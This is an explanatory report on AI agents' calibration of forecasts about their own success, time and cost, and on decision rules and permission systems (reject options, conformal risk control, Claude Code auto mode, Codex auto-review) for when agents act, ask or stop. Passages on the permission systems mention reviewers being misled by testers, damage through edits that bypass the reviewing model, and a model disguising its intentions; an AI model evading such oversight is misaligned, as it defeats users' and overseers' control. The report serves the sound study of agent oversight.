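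A model's forecasts can be accurate on average even if it can't tell long tasks from short ones. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programming tasks. Opus's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its forecasts looked fairly accurate, while GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were much too long. But when one task took ten times as long as another, Opus's forecast was typically only about 1.7 times as long, compared with about 7.8 times for Fable 5.1 in the main study.

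Forecasts of cost are wrong in the opposite direction. Lin and colleagues asked models to forecast the remaining cost of a task in units such as tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) or dollars. In all 20 combinations of model and type of task, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. The ranges they gave were also too narrow or in the wrong place. The share of ranges that contained the true cost ran from zero, for one model on information searches, to about half, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse.

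Whether an agent overestimates or underestimates determines which mistakes a cutoff produces. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol turns down any job it expects to take more than ten minutes. Because it typically overestimates by a factor of three, it would turn down many jobs it could finish in four or five minutes. If an agent underestimates costs and accepts any job it expects to cost less than $10, it would accept jobs that cost more than that, and would often discover the true cost only after spending most of the money.

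### Whether choices follow from forecasts

Overconfidence matters less if agents ignore their own forecasts when deciding what to do. Barkan and colleagues tested whether they do by offering models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming problem. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract or none would earn zero on average, and one that forecast perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

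Each model's choices closely matched a rule of accepting a contract when its stated chance of success was above a cutoff. A contract is worth accepting at any chance above 50%, but the models were cautious and generally required more than that. Many still accepted too many contracts because their forecasts were so high.

The models could still see earlier contracts, so they could learn from their failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, which allowed it to use its existing ability to tell which problems it could solve, though that ability had not improved.

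In an invented example, a model forecasts a 95% chance of success for 50 contracts, of which it can fulfil 35, and an 80% chance for another 50, of which it can fulfil 15. With a cutoff of 60%, it accepts all 100 and earns nothing. With a cutoff of 90%, it accepts only the first 50, succeeds on 35 and earns $20. Its AUC is 0.70 with either cutoff.

The models gave their forecast and decision in the same short reply, so the two might match closely only because the models avoid contradicting what they have just written. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ruled this out for a simpler choice. They measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an added option not to answer. Low confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of declining to answer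 in the second.

The researchers also changed the confidence of one model, Gemma 3 27B, directly. They measured how its internal activity on questions it had answered correctly with high confidence differed from its activity on questions it had answered correctly with low confidence. When they added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, it declined fewer of them, and when they subtracted it, the model declined more. This is good evidence that confidence causes the choice, at least in one small model answering quiz questions.

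The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would decline to answer, even though it distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. So even if a developer improves how a forecast is calculated, a worse forecast may still influence the model's decisions.

In many systems, the agent's forecast has no effect on whether a run stops. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if their recorded runs had ended the first time the model rated the task as impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 would have stopped 62 of its 169 failed runs, and GPT-5.2 Instant 124 of its 215. So stopping on a forecast can save money even when the model predicts failure late in a run,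 if losing a few successes is acceptable.

None of these experiments measured how often agents skip a check because they rate it as unnecessary. Researchers could measure this by planting faults that an optional check would reveal, asking the agent to estimate the risk, and recording whether it ran the check.

### Training agents to forecast better

Training can correct much of the overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method in which an agent attempts each task several times and states its confidence at every step of each attempt. The training rewards confidence that matches that attempt's final result. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

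The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its forecasts are therefore enough to decide at the start whether to hand a task to a person, but not whether to abandon an attempt that has gone wrong and restart.

Lin and colleagues trained a small model to forecast its success at the box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but even after further training, the ranges it predicted for its cost contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score when moved to another type of task, so a developer can't assume that an agent trained to forecast its success at programming will also do so accurately for research.

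### Agents compared with insurers, parole boards and lenders

Agents share several of the institutions' problems. When an agent stops early, no one learns whether it would have succeeded, just as a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The recorded outcome may not reflect the one that matters, as when code runs but produces the wrong business decision. And the user who is harmed by a mistake usually had no say in where the agent set the cutoff.

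Developers can study these problems far more easily than institutions can, because a developer can start an agent twice from the same point, once with its stopping rule and once without, and count how many abandoned tasks it would have finished. Louisiana can't observe what a prisoner would have done if released while it is still holding him. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran 3,442 attempts for one of their experiments, and their whole study used about $93,000 worth of model access and hardware.

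Large samples make overconfidence easy to detect. If an agent's true success rate is 35%, the rate measured on 100 tasks will usually be within about nine percentage points of that, which is precise enough to show that an average forecast of 73% is too high. With 1,000 tasks, the margin is about three points. Measuring overconfidence this way requires tasks whose answers can be checked. Much everyday work has no such answers, and a model's calibration on programming puzzles with automatic tests may not carry over to it.

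An agent can also easily make a new forecast after every step, whereas Walter's insurer relied on an estimate made near the start of her stay. This advantage is limited because an agent's later forecasts are not reliably better.

Agents' errors are also more uniform. Kentucky's judges responded to the same recommendation in different ways, so a defendant's treatment depended partly on the judge. Thousands of copies of one model will tend to be overconfident about the same kinds of task. A developer who finds the error can correct it in every copy at once, but until then, using a second copy to check the first provides little protection.

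Small changes in the wording of a question can alter an agent's forecasts. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 how long it would take to "finish" a task instead of "complete" it, the average forecast changed by about 11%. That is enough to move a 57-minute forecast past a one-hour cutoff.

A new model can err in the opposite direction from its predecessor. In preliminary tests for *AgentTime*, Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its programming work by an average of 20 points out of 100, while its successor, Opus 5, usually underrated its work by more than ten. The researchers had also changed how they asked the question, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who kept subtracting 20 points to correct for Opus 4.8's error would have made Opus 5's estimates worse. On one task, Opus 5 gave itself 86 when the true score was 99.5, and the old correction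 would have lowered its estimate to 66.

The heart-surgery model EuroSCORE drifted out of calibration over a decade, and federal officials review PATTERN once a year. Agents change much faster. Epoch AI published its results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in late October 2026, and by mid-November it was reporting on their successors.

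## Rules for when an AI agent should act, ask or stop

Developers can limit the damage from an agent's overconfident forecasts by setting rules for when it may act on them. Some rules balance the burden of asking a person against the harm a mistake would do, and others use past results to limit how often mistakes happen.

### The reject option

An agent about to delete files can delete them, leave them alone or ask the user first. Statisticians call asking a *reject option*, because the system declines to decide the case itself. Chow's rule, the standard rule for using this option, dates from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

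Suppose that asking costs a, a mistaken action costs e, and a correct action costs nothing. If p is the probability that the action is correct, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e. That is less than the cost of asking when:

p > 1 − a/e

If asking costs 1 and a mistake costs 20, the agent should act only when p is above 95%.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If actions that an agent rates 95% likely to succeed do so only 85% of the time, the average loss from acting is 0.15 × 20 = 3, compared with 1 for asking. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate cutoffs for different classes of case. A developer could set one cutoff for database changes and another for document edits, based on how often each kind of action had succeeded at a given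 stated probability. This requires many past cases of each kind, and a new model may need new cutoffs.

The agent can also stop without asking. If dropping a correct action costs s, stopping has an expected cost of p × s. Under the general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the agent should choose whichever of acting or stopping has the lower expected cost, unless asking costs less than both. If s is 4 and the other costs stay the same, the agent should stop when p is below 25%, ask between 25% and 95%, and act above 95%. If asking cost more than about 3.3, it would never be worthwhile, and the earlier cost-ratio formula would give a single cutoff between stopping and acting of 20/(20 + 4), or 83%.

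No single value of e suits every action an agent takes. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person. If the loss from undoing a mistake is only 0.5 and the loss from asking is 1, the agent shouldn't ask, however unsure it is. They propose comparing the expected result of stepping in with the expected result of letting the agent continue. This is a better basis for a decision than the risk of failure alone, but it requires estimating what the intervention would achieve, and researchers have no standard way to do that.

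### Tasks with many steps

If a task has 20 independent steps and each has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. An agent could apply a 95% cutoff correctly at every step and still fail most tasks like this.

If each of a task's 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, the agent will make one mistake per task on average, which is as bad for the user as being asked 20 questions. That may be acceptable if the user can fix each mistake separately. But if one mistake ruins the whole task, the user probably cares about the 36% chance of finishing without one. For a 95% chance of finishing, each step would need a 99.74% chance of success.

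The steps in a task are rarely independent, so multiplying their chances of success can give the wrong chance for the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues show this with an example in which a single coin toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds. A 50% forecast for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two forecasts gives 25%.

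The correct method is to multiply the chances of success at each step given that all the earlier steps succeeded. If λₜ is the chance that step t is the first to fail, given that the agent has reached it without a failure, the chance of completing T steps is:

R = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T)

In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Lin, Lan and colleagues found that an agent's successes on individual steps tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' overall success rates underestimated its chance of completing them all. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can also do better than this estimate, which treats every failed step as final.

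A developer who doesn't know how errors at different steps are related can use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk among the steps. With a 5% limit for a 20-step task, each step gets 0.25%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that this works however the errors are related but is too cautious when they tend to occur together. Such a low limit is also hard to check, because a developer would need about 1,200 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a step fails less than 0.25% of the time.

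### Tests that reward saying "I don't know"

Many of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, in which a software repair either passes its tests or fails. If a correct answer earns one point, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know".

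Their solution is to tell the model a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has a positive expected score when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Moving the second term to the other side and dividing by 1 − p gives p/(1 − p) > t/(1 − t), which holds exactly when p > t. The penalty, t/(1 − t), is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper gives 2, which is an error) and 9 points for 90%.

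This is Chow's rule expressed as a test score. If asking loses 1 point and a mistake loses 20, then compared with asking, a correct action gains 1 point and a mistake loses 19, which is also the penalty for a 95% target.

A tester can raise the target and check whether the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right. The model doesn't have to state a probability, which helps because its stated confidence may not match its behavior. However, developers would have to rescore familiar benchmarks, and models that now do well by guessing would drop in the rankings. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the method treats all wrong answers as equally bad. A penalty that reflected real harm would differ between applications and users, so they settle for explicit targets, even though these may be somewhat arbitrary.

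### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put limits around its new forecasts. Suppose a developer has recorded how long an agent took on each of 99 tasks and divided each time by the agent's forecast. To set a time limit that will hold for 90% of new tasks, the developer sorts the 99 ratios and takes the 90th smallest. If that ratio is 3.2, a new forecast of 15 minutes becomes a limit of 48 minutes.

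*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, with N past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the developer takes the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method assumes that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. With 99 past cases, the new task's ratio is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true however bad the forecasts are, although bad forecasts make the limits too wide to be useful.

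The guarantee applies only on average. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), an average guarantee can hide poor results on hard questions. If 80% of tasks are easy and their limits hold 98% of the time, the limits for the hard tasks could hold only 58% of the time and the average would still be 90%.

A related method, *conformal risk control*, sets a cutoff for action. A developer scores the risk of n past actions, finds out which were harmful, and chooses the highest cutoff for which:

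(harmful actions at or below the cutoff + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 past actions and a limit of 5%, the cutoff can let through at most 49 harmful ones.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap or text entry before it happens. If the score is above the cutoff, a second model decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or abandon the task. On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, the system scored 85% on a measure of intervention decisions that penalizes both missed and needless interventions, while the alternatives scored at most 57%. But its harm rate was 4.4%, slightly above the 3.6% of AutoGLM, a phone agent tested without an added safeguard. Its rate of needless interventions was 19% on these tasks and 0.4% on 150 ordinary ones.

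The limit in *CORA* applies to single actions. An agent that proposes 20 actions per task could stay within a 5% limit and still carry out one harmful action per task on average.

Exchangeability is also harder to assume in long tasks, because each step depends on the ones before it. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore treats a whole run as a single case. The steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as past runs are exchangeable with future ones. This assumption fails when the tools, the users or the agent change, so the method also gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones.

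They tested the method on a simple agent that looked up passages, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered questions. The target was to let failures through on at most 8% of tasks. Halfway through, they made the tasks much harder. A cutoff based only on the final answer then let failures through on 35.5% of tasks, and one based on whole runs but without the reweighting did so on 22.9%. The full method kept the figure to 5.5%, but it intervened on 86% of tasks.

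Even the 5.5% failure rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it is a share of all tasks, and the paper counts every task on which the system intervenes as having no failure. The system let through only 13.6% of tasks, and about 40% of those contained a failure. A user who sees only the completed work could reasonably expect an 8% limit to mean that at most 8% of that work contains a failure.

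Another approach is to keep adjusting the cutoff as results come in. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) does this for agents that try to limit what they spend on calls to other models. Its guarantee holds only in the long run, and only if the agent's behaviour stabilises.

### Permission systems in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention when they are asked so often. In *auto mode*, another model judges whether an action is safe enough to run without the user's approval.

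Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. Edits to files within the project also run without review because the user can inspect them later through version control. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the reviewing model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favors blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval.

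Anthropic published these error rates for the first check alone and for the whole process.

| | Quick check only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user authorised, missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reviewing model doesn't report a probability, but the choice between the two columns implies a judgment about how much worse a missed dangerous action is than a needless block. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 810 needless blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. The second stage is worth having unless a missed dangerous action is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. A needless block usually does little harm, because the agent looks for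 another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, partly because the agent could do damage through file edits that bypassed the reviewing model.

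Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users.

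An agent should ask less often when the person reviewing its actions misses mistakes. Chow's rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If the person catches only a share k of mistaken actions and never refuses a correct one, the agent should act when p is above 1 − a/(k × e). With a = 1, e = 20 and k = 13.6%, the cutoff falls from 95% to 63%. People would also catch fewer mistakes if being asked more often made them less attentive. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

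Auto mode became the default for several of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex can act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any action that goes beyond it. In a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Only three of those refusals led Codex to stop and ask the user. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went further than the user wanted. Trębacz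 and colleagues warn that testers were able to mislead the reviewer. They also warn that it offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Updated forecasts and review bands

Insurers, parole boards and lenders could adopt several of the same safeguards, such as updating the forecast as a case develops. An agent with a 5% chance of failing at each of 20 steps starts with a 36% chance of finishing, which rises to 77% after 15 successful steps. If a rule held it to its first forecast, it would give up on a task that it would now probably complete. An insurer makes a similar mistake when it holds a patient to a discharge date forecast on admission.

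Each update takes staff time or computing and may add little. Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based only on how many steps they had taken.

Frequent checks also give an organisation more chances to stop wrongly. If each review has a 5% chance of ending coverage for a patient who still needs care, eight independent reviews will wrongly end it for 34% of such patients. Opoku and Banahene's method includes an alarm designed to avoid this problem. It keeps a running score, starting at 1, of the evidence that risk is too high. The score is designed not to tend to grow while the risk is acceptable. If the risk stays acceptable, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks it.

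A *review band* sends cases near the cutoff to a person and decides the rest automatically. It is the institutional version of the range in which an agent should ask. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of a tumour that a system should decline to classify, because a wrong diagnosis would have severe consequences and a reliable one takes expertise. A band also keeps small measurement errors from deciding a case. A lender with a band from 610 to 630 would review a borrower whose credit score is 618 at one bureau and 624 at another, whichever bureau it used.

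The main drawback is that review takes time, which is wasted if the reviewers have no information beyond the score. A band also replaces one cutoff with two, and mortgage defaults jumped at both ends of Freddie Mac's band from 620 to 660.

### Random exceptions

Random exceptions to a cutoff, like the loans Monedo approved in Spain, reveal outcomes that the cutoff would hide. Suppose 10,000 applicants a year fall below a lender's cutoff, and the lender approves 200 of them at random. If 30% of the 200 default, the lender can estimate that 30% of all 10,000 would default, give or take about six percentage points. If each default loses $3,000 and each repaid loan earns $500, the experiment costs $110,000. The lender can compare that with what it might gain from a better cutoff.

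The main objection to making random exceptions to a cutoff is that people may be hurt for the sake of data. A loan default hurts the borrower as well as the lender, and a parole board could hardly release prisoners by lottery. The objection is weaker when the exception favours the person and puts nobody else at risk, as when an insurer pays for extra days of care for a random 2% of the patients whose coverage it was about to end. A developer can often avoid the problem by running an agent's blocked actions on a copy of the system.

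Random checks are also a poor way to find rare mistakes. If one in 5,000 of the actions that a permission system allows is harmful, a reviewer who checks 10,000 of them will find about two. So developers also need to search for likely failures and create artificial ones.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer a way to limit the harm from experimenting. They use data from an existing policy known to be safe to calculate how far a new policy can depart from it without exceeding the user's chosen level of risk. Their experiments include question answering and the design of biological molecules. The method would be harder to apply in lending, because a lender's safe policy provides no data on the applicants it always rejects.

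### Trials and expiry dates

Anthropic's test on 1,053 people was more informative than its error rates for the reviewing model alone, because it compared auto mode with the practice it would replace. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. But the test measured refusals of a planted command, and did not compare the damage users suffer in real work under each system.

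A full trial would randomly assign users or teams to one system and count serious incidents. Such incidents are rare, so the trial would need many users and a long time. The main objection is that the developer may replace the model before the trial ends. Testing the rule on many planted cases is faster, but it can miss problems that nobody thought to plant.

Because models and their users change, each validation should have an expiry date, after which the organisation has to test again or stop relying on the cutoff. For agents, a new model or tool should end the validation early. Anthropic's August article included an outside comparison of Claude Code and Codex, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time the article appeared three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer, which Anthropic noted could change the results.

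Revalidation takes a lot of work because someone has to establish the right answer for hundreds or thousands of new cases. A fixed date for revalidation is also arbitrary, and can be too late if conditions change suddenly. Opoku and Banahene suggest monitoring how many past runs still resemble the current ones closely enough to count as evidence. When that number is low, they recommend collecting new data or sending more cases to people.

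A cutoff with an expiry date also needs a stated fallback, or staff will probably keep using it after it expires. An agent can go back to asking before it acts, and a lender can return to manual review.
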